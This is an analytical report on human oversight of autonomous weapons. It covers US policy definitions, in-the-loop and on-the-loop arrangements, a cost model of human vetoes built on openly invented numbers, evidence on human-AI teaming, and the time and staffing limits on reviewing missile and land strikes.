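# How human oversight of autonomous weapons fails

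## What does human oversight of an autonomous weapon consist of?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Some are already in service, including guns that shoot down incoming shells and drones that hunt for radars. Governments that field them generally promise that a person will set the weapon's limits, approve its attacks, watch it work, or be able to stop it. The term "human oversight" covers all of these arrangements, though they differ considerably in what they can prevent.

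### Which weapons count as autonomous

The usual definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how the American military develops and uses these weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...", where "engage" means attack. The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US policy autonomy weapons systems* (2023) pointed out that "human" had been removed, but the change makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the administration had not published one by late September, according to the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

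The Department counts a target as "selected" when someone has identified an individual object or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. An officer who fires a missile at a tank column that a scout has reported has therefore selected the target, even if the missile steers itself. An officer who sends a munition to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley has approved only a description, and the weapon's sensors look for something that fits it. The British campaign group Article 36 stressed in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that the user of such a weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the force will land.

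Israel's Harpy NG works this way. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It can search an assigned area for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attack one without human approval.

A target-recommendation system is software that proposes targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. The best-known example is Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the first phase of the war that began in October 2023. People authorised the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon.

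The line between the two can be thin. The U.S. Department of Defense has a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which may find, track, identify and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. In practice that decision may be a single click. Article 36 therefore supported draft language that would treat a weapon as autonomous if it needs only nominal human input after activation. Because the line is thin, evidence about Lavender also bears on autonomous weapons. A person who approves a machine's list and a person who watches a machine attack have much the same task of noticing the machine's mistakes.

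### The steps of an attack

In this report, the operator runs the weapon and approves or aborts its attacks. The supervisor monitors one or more weapons or operators and can overrule them.

In their Lieber Institute article, Mako and Al-Thani describe a hypothetical attack in which an American destroyer in the Red Sea launches a semi-autonomous loitering munition toward a suspected hostile vessel. Software identifies and tracks the vessel and any small boats near it, and the operator has to exercise judgement before authorising the strike. Oversight begins before launch, when there is no particular boat to judge. A commander limits the attack to a stretch of sea, a period of time and certain kinds of vessel, and specifies which rules of engagement apply (the orders that state when force is allowed). The attack itself then has five steps.

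1. Detect. The munition's sensors pick up a contact on the water. The operator has nothing to do yet.
2. Identify. The software classifies the contact as an attack boat and not, say, a fishing boat. The operator can look at the same picture and compare it with whatever else the ship knows, such as radio traffic or the boat's earlier course.
3. Decide. This is the point at which the operator approves the attack or refuses it. In an autonomous weapon the software settles the matter.
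4. Fire. For a loitering munition this means the final dive. If the munition accepts an abort command and the radio link holds, the operator can still call it off until the last seconds.
5. Assess. The crew works out what the munition hit and whether to strike again. Investigators may go through the recordings later.

A veto is a person's refusal or cancellation of an attack that the machine has proposed or begun. It includes both the refusal at step three and the abort at step four. A veto is meant to stop a wrong attack, which is an attack on a person or object that nobody should have attacked. Sometimes it will stop a correct and lawful attack, which is a false veto. American policy has a narrower term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If an operator mistakes a fishing boat for an attack boat and deliberately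 approves a strike on it, the strike is a wrong attack but arguably not an unintended engagement.

These points of action are poor substitutes for one another. Limits set beforehand can rule out classes of mistake, for instance by keeping the munition away from fishing grounds, but they cannot correct an error about one boat inside the permitted area. Requiring a person to approve each strike can catch that error, but it needs somebody's attention every time. Review afterwards comes too late for the boat's crew, though it can lead to changes in the limits or the software before the next launch.

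### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort these arrangements by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, no attack happens unless a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can guide or stop the weapon after launch; Wood (2026) calls this "off the loop" in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. An operator who does nothing, whether asleep, confused or looking at another screen, prevents an attack in the first arrangement and permits it in the second.

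The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers any weapon that can pick and attack targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. American policy does not require a human in the loop. The Washington think tank CSIS points out, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

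One system can pass through all three positions in an afternoon. Some weapons have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and the crew of an air-defence battery might approve each shot when there are few threats, then let the system fire by itself when dozens of missiles arrive together. A broken radio link can move a weapon from on the loop to out of the loop without anyone choosing it. A weapon can also move back toward human control. The U.S. Department of Defense requires that a weapon unable to finish an engagement within the intended time and area either end it or get further input from an operator. A statement that a weapon "has a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the mode and the conditions.

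### What oversight is for

Supporters of human oversight give three reasons for it, and they are separate reasons.

One purpose of human oversight is to catch the machine's errors. Machines and people tend to make different mistakes. In tests during the 2010s, researchers got image-recognition software to mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle, which no soldier would do. Software has improved enormously since, but the case for human review still rests on that difference. If the same decoy fools both the sensor and the operator, the operator won't catch the error.

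Another task of human oversight is to make the legal judgement. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacking when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and identifying a target correctly does not settle whether the harm would be excessive. Even the United States, which opposes new treaty rules, holds that existing law requires human judgement on all three duties.

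The last purpose is to keep a person responsible for each killing, since a court can try a commander but not a munition. Some people also argue that killing someone without a human deciding on that death violates the person's dignity.

A check can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target Lavender proposed, and Mako and Al-Thani describe them as often little more than a rubber stamp. Someone had approved each strike, so the third purpose was formally met, but twenty seconds leaves very little time for the first. Similarly, a reviewer whose only job is to confirm that the object on the screen is a tank may catch many misidentifications but never consider the apartment block behind the tank.

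Wood argues that limits set in advance can keep an autonomous weapon under its user's control even if nobody can recall it. He compares such a weapon to a smart office thermostat that he can adjust only early in the morning. The thermostat notices his thick sweater and cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood holds that the thermostat is under his control throughout, and that he is at fault for not thinking of the colleague. This is a persuasive account of responsibility, at least for users who act in good faith, as Wood assumes they do. But assigning responsibility to Wood doesn't protect the colleague, who needs somebody to be able to turn the heating up later in the day.

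### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" means that human control over attacks must be real and not only formal. Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase around 2013, when he urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons by requiring such control "over individual attacks". He and his organisation said little at first about what it would involve. A later Article 36 paper, *A36 march GGE briefing note* (2025), lists informed moral and legal assessment among the core elements, along with weapons whose behaviour is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. People disagree about how much control counts as meaningful. To some it means a hand on the trigger, as Holland Michel (2026) observes in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, while to others an engineer who wrote the targeting code exercises part of the control. The first reading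 would ban autonomous weapons and the second would exclude hardly any, so states argue about the word as a way of arguing about the ban. Australia, in a United Nations transcript of the Geneva talks on these weapons, calls the phrase "vague and subject to differing interpretations". It supported the compromise "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as did Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom; Austria and Belgium went along but would have preferred "meaningful", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United States rejects the term "human control" itself. In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care", arguing that no fixed threshold suits every weapon and mission. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the label as secondary and calls for an explicit ban on systems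 that inherently lack such control. In November 2026 the states agreed to talk for two more years without committing to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Five conditions for a working veto

The dispute over wording leaves open the practical question of what a person needs, at the moment of an attack, to be able to stop it. This report uses a list of five things: time, a working link to the weapon, adequate information, independent judgement and the authority to refuse. The list is this report's own and not a legal test. In each failure discussed in later sections, at least one of the five is missing.

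The operator needs enough time to see the proposed attack, think about it and act before the damage is done. The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator's time starts when the target appears on the screen, which may be well after the software found it.

The link must let the weapon show the operator what it is about to do and let the operator's commands reach the weapon. In a lost link, the weapon can no longer send to or receive from its operator. The link can also fail partially. In the worst such case, the operator still receives video but cannot abort the attack because the command does not reach the weapon.

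An operator needs adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's weaknesses. The U.S. Department of Defense asks for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give clear feedback on the state of the system. Such interfaces help, but an operator can understand one and still see only the label "hostile vessel", with nothing to check it against. Wood notes that pressing the release button does not show that a person understands the situation or the weapon's limits.

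Independent judgement means that the operator uses the information to reach a view that could differ from the machine's. Holland Michel complains that current proposals require operators to have the means of control but not to use them, so "a kill-switch that you'll never touch" could meet the requirement. Tiredness, stress and distraction weaken judgement, as does automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

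An operator's authority to refuse a strike depends partly on the rules and partly on how the unit treats people who invoke them. An operator who has a formal veto but must justify every use of it to a superior who wants more strikes will probably use it less often than the evidence calls for.

When either of the first two conditions fails, because time runs out or the link breaks, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead. Requiring approval does not protect against the other three failures. An operator with poor information, no independent judgement or no real freedom to refuse will approve the wrong attack, just as they would fail to veto it. Holding fire can also do harm, because a ship whose defences wait for an approval that never comes will be hit by the missile.

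## When does a human veto prevent more harm than it causes?

An operator can cause harm by vetoing a correct attack. If the operator on the Red Sea destroyer mistakes an attack boat for a fishing boat and spares it, the boat may reach the ship. Whether the veto prevents more harm than it causes depends on how often the operator stops wrong attacks, how often the operator stops correct ones, and how much harm is at stake in each case.

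### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A machine proposes N attacks, and a share e of them is wrong. A reviewer stops a wrong attack with probability d and a correct one with probability f. The reviewer therefore stops N·e·d wrong attacks, lets N·e·(1−d) go ahead, and loses N·(1−e)·f correct attacks to false vetoes. Let H be the average harm of a wrong attack and L the average loss from a false veto. Leaving delay aside, the veto pays if

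e·d·H > (1−e)·f·L

Nobody has a common unit for H and L, so it is more useful to calculate the ratio between them at which the veto breaks even. For example, a reviewer of 1,000 proposed attacks might stop half of the wrong ones (d = 0.5) and 5% of the correct ones (f = 0.05).

| Share of proposals that are wrong (e) | Wrong attacks stopped | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Correct attacks lost | The veto pays if H exceeds |
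| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 0.9 L |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 | about 50 | 9.9 L |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 50 | 99.9 L |

When one proposed attack in ten is wrong, a human reviewer is worth having even if a wrong attack is slightly less bad than a false veto. When one in a hundred is wrong, a wrong attack has to be about ten times as bad as a false veto for an equally skilled reviewer to be worth having. This is because the more accurate machine leaves fewer mistakes to catch and slightly more correct attacks to cancel by accident. Out of 1,000 proposals, the more accurate machine makes 10 wrong attacks without a reviewer, while the less accurate one makes 50 with a reviewer.

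Both d and f would change as the machine improved. The remaining mistakes would probably be hard to spot, and operators who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them, so d would tend to fall. But f might fall too, as operators learn that the machine is usually right, and halving f halves the ratio that the veto needs.

Every review also takes time and staff, including the reviews that end in approval. If c is that burden per proposed attack, the veto prevents more harm than it causes only if e·d·H > (1−e)·f·L + c. Setting c at 1% of L raises the minimum H from 0.9L to 1.1L for the worse machine and from 9.9L to 11.9L for the better one. The staff part of c depends on how many reviewers a given flow of targets needs. The delay part depends on the target. A radar mast will still be there in ten minutes, but a mobile rocket launcher may have fired and driven off. *The Autonomous Battlefield*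 (2026) describes missions in eastern Ukraine that machines increasingly carry out "at speeds no human can match", and against an opponent like that even a short wait can do serious harm. Waiting sometimes helps, because another minute of video may show children getting out of a car, which raises d in the model.

L varies at least as much as H does. A false veto of a strike on an ammunition truck may only delay the strike by a day, but a false veto of a shot at an incoming missile may result in the loss of the ship and its crew. So a reviewer who is a sensible safeguard for strikes on land can be dangerous when overseeing a ship's defences, even with the same error rates.

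### Can requiring approval raise casualties?

Some people argue that once machines are accurate enough, requiring human approval will get more people killed. A veto can't add a wrong attack, so any extra deaths must come from correct attacks that the operator cancels or delays. For example, a rocket launcher that the operator spares might go on to shell a town, or a commander who has lost the chance of a precise strike might order a heavier bombardment instead.

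Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong attack kills four civilians on average and that every two false vetoes lead to one death on average. With the less accurate machine, the reviewer in the table saves 200 lives, while the false vetoes lead to about 22 deaths. With the machine that errs one time in a hundred, the reviewer saves 20 lives, while the false vetoes lead to about 25 deaths.

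A human veto can cause more harm than it prevents. Showing that it does requires an estimate of the deaths that follow from cancelled strikes, which an army would find very hard to measure. The number will also differ greatly between targets. It may be large for a battery that is firing on a city and close to zero for a low-ranking suspected fighter asleep at home. If it is close to zero, requiring human approval saves lives even if the machine is very accurate.

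### What experiments on people and machines have found

Much of the argument depends on whether people improve a machine's decisions at all. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest attempt to answer this from data collected before the spread of chatbots. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did a task alone, how well the AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together. These gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

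Combinations of people and AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two, there was a loss of 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, as they do when they approve or refuse a strike. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19 that might be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also how target approval works.

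The relative skill of the person and the machine made the biggest difference. Adding people to the AI improved on both when people were better alone (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. That is a problem for human oversight, since armies buy autonomous weapons largely to outdo their own people. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports critics' complaint that the people whose imperfections the system was supposed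 to overcome end up supervising it.

Later studies found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI with almost entirely different studies, using AI agents to find them and extract the numbers. People with AI again did better than people without it (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The replication is useful but not fully independent, because the same team did both analyses, and its checks on the AI agents' work were small. In a separate experiment on detecting lies, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw the predictions of a model with about 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time, less often than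 if they had copied the model.

These results weaken the case for human approval on grounds of accuracy, but they don't show that a veto does more harm than good. An accuracy score counts all mistakes equally, which means setting H equal to L. On that assumption, the reviewer in the table helps only if the machine is wrong more than about 9% of the time. With the machine that errs 1% of the time, the reviewer lowers accuracy from 99% to about 94.5%. But if killing a family is twenty times as bad as letting a truck get away, that reviewer still prevents more harm than they cause.

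Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping people involved if they reduce rare but very harmful errors. The benefit depends on which errors they catch. Suppose nine of the better machine's ten wrong attacks each do five times as much harm as a false veto, and the tenth hits a full hospital and does 200 times as much harm as a false veto. A reviewer with an even chance of stopping each attack prevents 122.5L of harm on average, far more than the 49.5L that false vetoes cause. A reviewer who stops half of the other nine on average but would never stop the hospital attack prevents only 22.5L. These two reviewers can't be told apart from an average score for human–machine teams.

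The best figures for d and f come from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time. People whose first judgement contradicted the AI's advice switched to it in only 34% of cases when the advice was correct, and kept their own judgement in 80% of cases when it was wrong. Combining these rates with how often each kind of disagreement arose gives a d of roughly 0.45 and an f of roughly 0.18, assuming that people who already agreed with the AI did not change their minds.

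This d is close to the one in the invented example, but f is more than three times as high. With these rates and a machine that errs one time in a hundred, a wrong attack would have to be about forty times as bad as a false veto for the human veto to prevent as much harm as it causes. I would not put much weight on the exact number, because trained operators with a nearly perfect machine would probably overrule it less often than these participants did, and none of the participants was deciding whether to kill anyone. Still, judging from these data, false vetoes can be common, and the debate about oversight is mostly about failures to veto wrong attacks.

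### When the person and the machine see the same thing

The value of d depends heavily on where the operator's information comes from. Suppose a boat is equally likely to be hostile or harmless until a thermal image raises the odds that it is hostile to four to one. The software reports "hostile" from that image, and the operator looks at the same image and agrees. If the operator counts these as two independent pieces of evidence, the odds appear to be sixteen to one (94%), when the image supports only four to one (80%). An operator that confident is unlikely to veto the strike.

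Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a physician who does not realise that an AI recommendation already takes key test results into account, and so counts them again. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the person and the AI each have a set of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. A person who weighs everything correctly never makes the team worse than either member alone, but adds nothing if the AI already has all of that person's clues. A person who ignores the overlap can do harm, and when the overlap is large, a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate because it supplies more shared evidence to count twice.

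A better machine does not necessarily reduce the overlap. Kong and colleagues show that if an AI improves by drawing more clues at random from the same pool, the expected overlap stays the same. Similarly, a better classifier running on a weapon's existing camera feed won't give the operator anything new to check it against. The separate information has to come from another source, such as radio traffic. If an operator who has only the machine's picture catches one wrong attack in ten instead of one in two, the break-even ratio for the better machine in the table rises from 9.9 to 49.5.

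In the model, the AI makes proper use of the clues it has, which leaves out one advantage of the human operator. Real image classifiers can misread a clear picture, as when software classified a turtle as a rifle, and a person looking at the same picture may notice the error at once. Sharing data between the operator and the AI is most damaging when the data are misleading, for example because of a decoy, smoke, or an old intelligence file with the wrong name on it.

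Berger and colleagues also found that people and machines tend to fail on the same cases even when neither influences the other. They simulated having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, deciding when they disagree. This was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

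The tie-breaker system was more accurate only because it overruled the AI less often when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the system did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. If the same pattern held for attacks, and the AI were as accurate as it was in these data, the system would avoid about eight false vetoes per hundred proposals but let through nearly three more wrong attacks. It would be the better choice only if a wrong attack were less than about three times as bad as a false veto. Few people would accept that ratio for strikes near civilians, although it might be about right for missile defence.

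### Davidovic's case against requiring approval

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues against treating a human in the loop as the solution in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022). She shares the goals of those who call for human control, above all fewer civilian deaths, but doubts that human approval reliably serves those goals.

She begins with the empirical argument that some weapons may work less well with a person in the loop. A ship's self-defence system has to respond faster than a person can. In CODE, an American project in which one person supervises a group of drones, hundreds of aircraft might share information and change their behaviour in real time, in ways the supervisor would struggle to interpret. If such a system turns out to be safer without a person, she argues, nobody can justify keeping one there on grounds of safety.

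This conditional is hard to dispute, but it leaves open what "works better" means. Without a person, a system might hit more of the right targets and also more of the wrong ones, and then the answer depends on H and L again.

Davidovic also worries that human control may be an illusion even when the operator has plenty of time and information. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when the operators make mistakes, the developers adjust the display or the training. She imagines testers who keep rejecting a correct identification because the target stands next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the distracting object from the screen, and the testers then rightly trust the software. Operators still have a veto, but the developers have shaped the display so that operators will rarely use it.

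This seems to me her most original point, and it can be taken further. In the model's terms, the developers have lowered f. But an operator who no longer sees something that looks like a school bus will not see a real school bus either, so the same change may lower d. Tests will reveal any drop in d only if they include enough real school buses. If the software is nearly always right in a test, designs that make the operator agree with it will score better.

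Davidovic's last argument concerns the morality of the decision itself. Suppose a man in enemy uniform, in known enemy territory, is carrying a rocket launcher toward a friendly base. An operator could identify him from those facts and order a strike, or a commander could set an autonomous base-defence system to attack anyone who meets the same conditions. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two if the data are equally good. She adds that a person should of course confirm each target if doing so makes the system safer.

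The comparison depends mostly on the proviso that the data are equally good. As with Wood's office thermostat, conditions set in the morning cannot allow for what nobody foresaw, whereas an operator watching the target at the time can react to it. In a cluttered place, decisions made in advance and decisions made at the time will rarely be based on equally good data, though they might be in open sea or empty airspace. The comparison also won't persuade people who object on grounds of dignity, because they object to how the death comes about, not to the error rate.

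Davidovic still sees a role for people. The commander of a ship with Aegis, an American air-defence system that can engage more than a hundred targets at once, chooses in advance how much autonomy the system will have against each kind of threat, and she counts that as human judgement too. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) similarly recommends that American policy define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement and stop focusing so narrowly on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. Davidovic, in a later article that her institute PRIO (2025) summarises, asks policymakers to state why they want people involved, what kind of involvement they want, and what exactly the policy governs. Stating the reason matters because a government that keeps a person in the loop only to bear responsibility should not present this as protection for civilians.

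### What an error count leaves out

The analysis so far has assumed that e is known. In practice, a test team estimates it by showing the machine a set of objects and counting how often it mislabels them. But an attack can be wrong even when the label is right. A fighter in enemy uniform who has thrown down his rifle and raised his hands is still a fighter, but the law of armed conflict forbids attacking him once he has clearly surrendered. A test that checks only whether the software recognised a fighter would score the attack as correct.

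Such omissions can change the result a great deal. Suppose tests put the machine's error rate at 1%, but another 4% of its proposals are wrong for reasons the tests did not record. The true e is then 5%, and the veto's break-even ratio in the example drops from 9.9 to 1.9. This is the strongest reply to the claim that accurate machines make human approval obsolete, but it works only if the operator can see the raised hands. An operator who gets a two-minute-old still image labeled "combatant" will catch few of these mistakes.

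In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former U.S. Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement using a case in which his own failed. By his account, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

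Ramos thinks AI might have prevented this by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions between them, but he would not let it make the decision. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but that close combat on the ground depends on context and intent. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A figure in a second-floor window could be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot. Soldiers infer which from behaviour and social cues, and Ramos believes more data and computing power will not give machines this ability.

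His story supports only part of this. It shows an experienced leader taking responsibility, which no machine can do. It also shows him approving a mistaken attack despite having good troops, working radios and air support, because all his sources agreed. The agreement between the snipers and the machine-gun team may have looked like independent confirmation, but both were watching the same smoky ridgeline and expecting the same enemy. Nothing in the episode suggests that a person in his position would have vetoed the same attack if a machine had proposed it. His claim about what AI will never be able to do is a prediction, which the incident can't confirm. His distinction between the open ocean and the street is more convincing, because context matters far more in the street.

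Decisions not to shoot are even harder to count. Paul Scharre, another former Ranger, described a mission on the Afghan–Pakistani border in a lecture reported in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. A girl of five or six circled his team with a herd of goats, and the soldiers realised that she was reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre said the rules of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but the team considered it out of the question.

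If a machine had proposed that attack, a test based on the law would have scored the proposal as correct and the soldiers' refusal as a false veto. Most people would say the refusal was right. One could fix the model by counting the attack as wrong regardless of the law, but then somebody has to decide, case by case, which lawful killings are wrong, and people with different values will arrive at different error rates for the same machine. The refusal also put soldiers at risk, since the girl could go on reporting. A fair count would include the risk that restraint creates for soldiers as well as the people it spares.

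Scholars disagree about whether people bring more humanity to war than machines do. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critiques that rest on machines' lack of human understanding and compassion, but *Crimes of Dispassion* argues from the history of systematic killing that autonomous weapons weaken moral restraint. Soldiers do kill out of fear, anger or revenge. That is a reason not to let them choose targets, but a much weaker reason to deny them a veto, because an operator who can only refuse attacks cannot add any of his own. At worst, an angry operator will approve every attack the machine proposes, and the machine would have carried out those attacks without him.

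## Is there enough time to review each attack?

An operator can run out of time in two ways. A missile may hit before anyone can judge whether to shoot at it, or a machine may propose targets faster than the people on duty can review them. Hiring more reviewers solves the second problem, but it doesn't give anyone more time to judge an incoming missile.

### When a missile leaves only seconds

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an anti-ship missile 10 kilometres away. At 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, the missile arrives in just under 15 seconds. The crew has less time than that to decide, because their own missile needs time to reach it. Sea Sparrow, a defensive missile carried by warships, takes 6 seconds to reach its shortest optimum intercept range of 1.5 kilometres, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).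 The incoming missile gets to that point 12.5 seconds after detection, so a person who approves the shot has about 6.5 seconds to notice the alert, recognise the threat and decide.

Noticing a signal is the fastest step in reviewing an attack. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* cites average reaction times of 200 to 600 milliseconds to a simple visual signal. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) attribute part of the delay in recent studies to the computers that measured it. A weapon's console will also add some delay.

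Recognition is slower. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reviews research in which people took 5 to 6 seconds to compare two photographs of faces when nobody hurried them. They were right about 60% of the time with only 0.2 seconds to look, and nearly 90% with 2 seconds. These figures are only a rough guide for radar operators, who rely more on speed, height and heading than on appearance.

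The closest well-studied case to the decision itself is a driver taking over from a self-driving car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and much more slowly when they were using a handheld device. According to Visual Expert, a consultant's website, take-over can last four seconds or more, and a safe allowance is longer than seven. These times run from the alarm to the driver's response, so they include noticing the alarm. An operator who is watching the screen and expecting an attack should be quicker than a driver looking at a phone, but the operator also has to work out whether the approaching object is an airliner.

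An alert operator might therefore have time to approve one shot, but not to check the target again. Faster missiles leave too little time even to approve the shot. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* reports that the Phalanx, an American close-in gun, has a range of a couple of miles, and that some supersonic missiles travel half a mile to a mile per second. Such a missile would hit the ship two to four seconds after coming into the gun's range.

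Close-in defences have automatic modes because a person may not react fast enough to stop an attack. The U.S. Navy's close-in weapons exist to provide "automated responses that exceed human reaction times" (Kunstmann, *Close-in Weapons Systems*, 2025). One of them, Phalanx, also has a manual mode, in which it identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, it detects, evaluates, tracks and attacks the threat, then assesses whether the threat has been destroyed (U.S. Navy, *MK 15*, 2021). The navy has also adapted Phalanx to protect sites on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

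An automatic mode can still let a person veto shots, as Sea Sparrow's does. But stopping a wrong shot takes about as long as approving a correct one, so an operator who doesn't have time to approve shots usually won't have time to veto them either. People exercise most of their control earlier, by deciding when to switch the system on, in which directions it may fire and which aircraft it must ignore. Better sensors also give the crew more time. If a patrol aircraft reports the same missile at 40 kilometres, the crew has almost a minute.

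### When there are more targets than reviewers

Strikes on land usually leave more time for any single target, but reviewers run short of time because there are so many targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. After three weeks, the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day (Al-Monitor, 2026). The table shows how much work it takes to review 1,000 targets in a day if reviewers never pause and targets arrive evenly.

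| Review time per target | Total work | Reviewers needed at any moment | Eight-hour shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, for part of the day | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 2 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 | 125 |

If a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day, one person can review them all in under six hours at 20 seconds each. Journalists reported that 20-second figure from Gaza, though *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says it was probably wrong. Ten minutes per target would require about seven people on duty around the clock, and a full hour would require 125 people working eight-hour shifts. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably spare 125 people, so giving each target only 20 seconds is a choice about staffing.

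Reviewers need training, security clearance and access to the intelligence behind each target, so an army can't add them quickly. One commander may also have to give final approval, and spending a minute on each of 1,000 targets would take almost 17 hours. But the commander can delegate, and staff can review many fixed targets in the weeks before a war, though a building's use may change between the review and the strike.

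Hurrying the existing staff makes them less accurate. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* describes an experiment in which participants searched X-ray images for threats. They were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points when a threat was present and by 4 points when there was none, so the extra errors were mostly missed threats. If reviewers looking for signs that an attack is wrong behave the same way, they will let through more wrong attacks when hurried and also wrongly veto some others.

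### Why queues form before the staff run out

Targets don't arrive evenly, so an office with just enough reviewers will build up a queue. The standard model of a single reviewer assumes targets arrive at random and review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Let s be the average review time and ρ the share of time the reviewer is busy.

A new case finds L cases ahead of it on average, including the one under review. It waits L·s and then takes s itself, so it stays for (L+1)·s. During one average review time, ρ new cases arrive, so about ρ·(L+1) arrive during the whole stay. If the queue is neither growing nor shrinking in the long run, a case leaves as many behind it as it found ahead of it:

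L = ρ·(L+1), so L = ρ/(1−ρ)

If a reviewer is busy 90% of the time, each case waits an average of nine review times before anyone looks at it. If a review takes ten minutes, that is an hour and a half. At 50% busy the wait is one review time, and at 95% it is 19. The wait would be half as long if every review took the same time, but it grows when targets arrive in bursts, as they do in battle.

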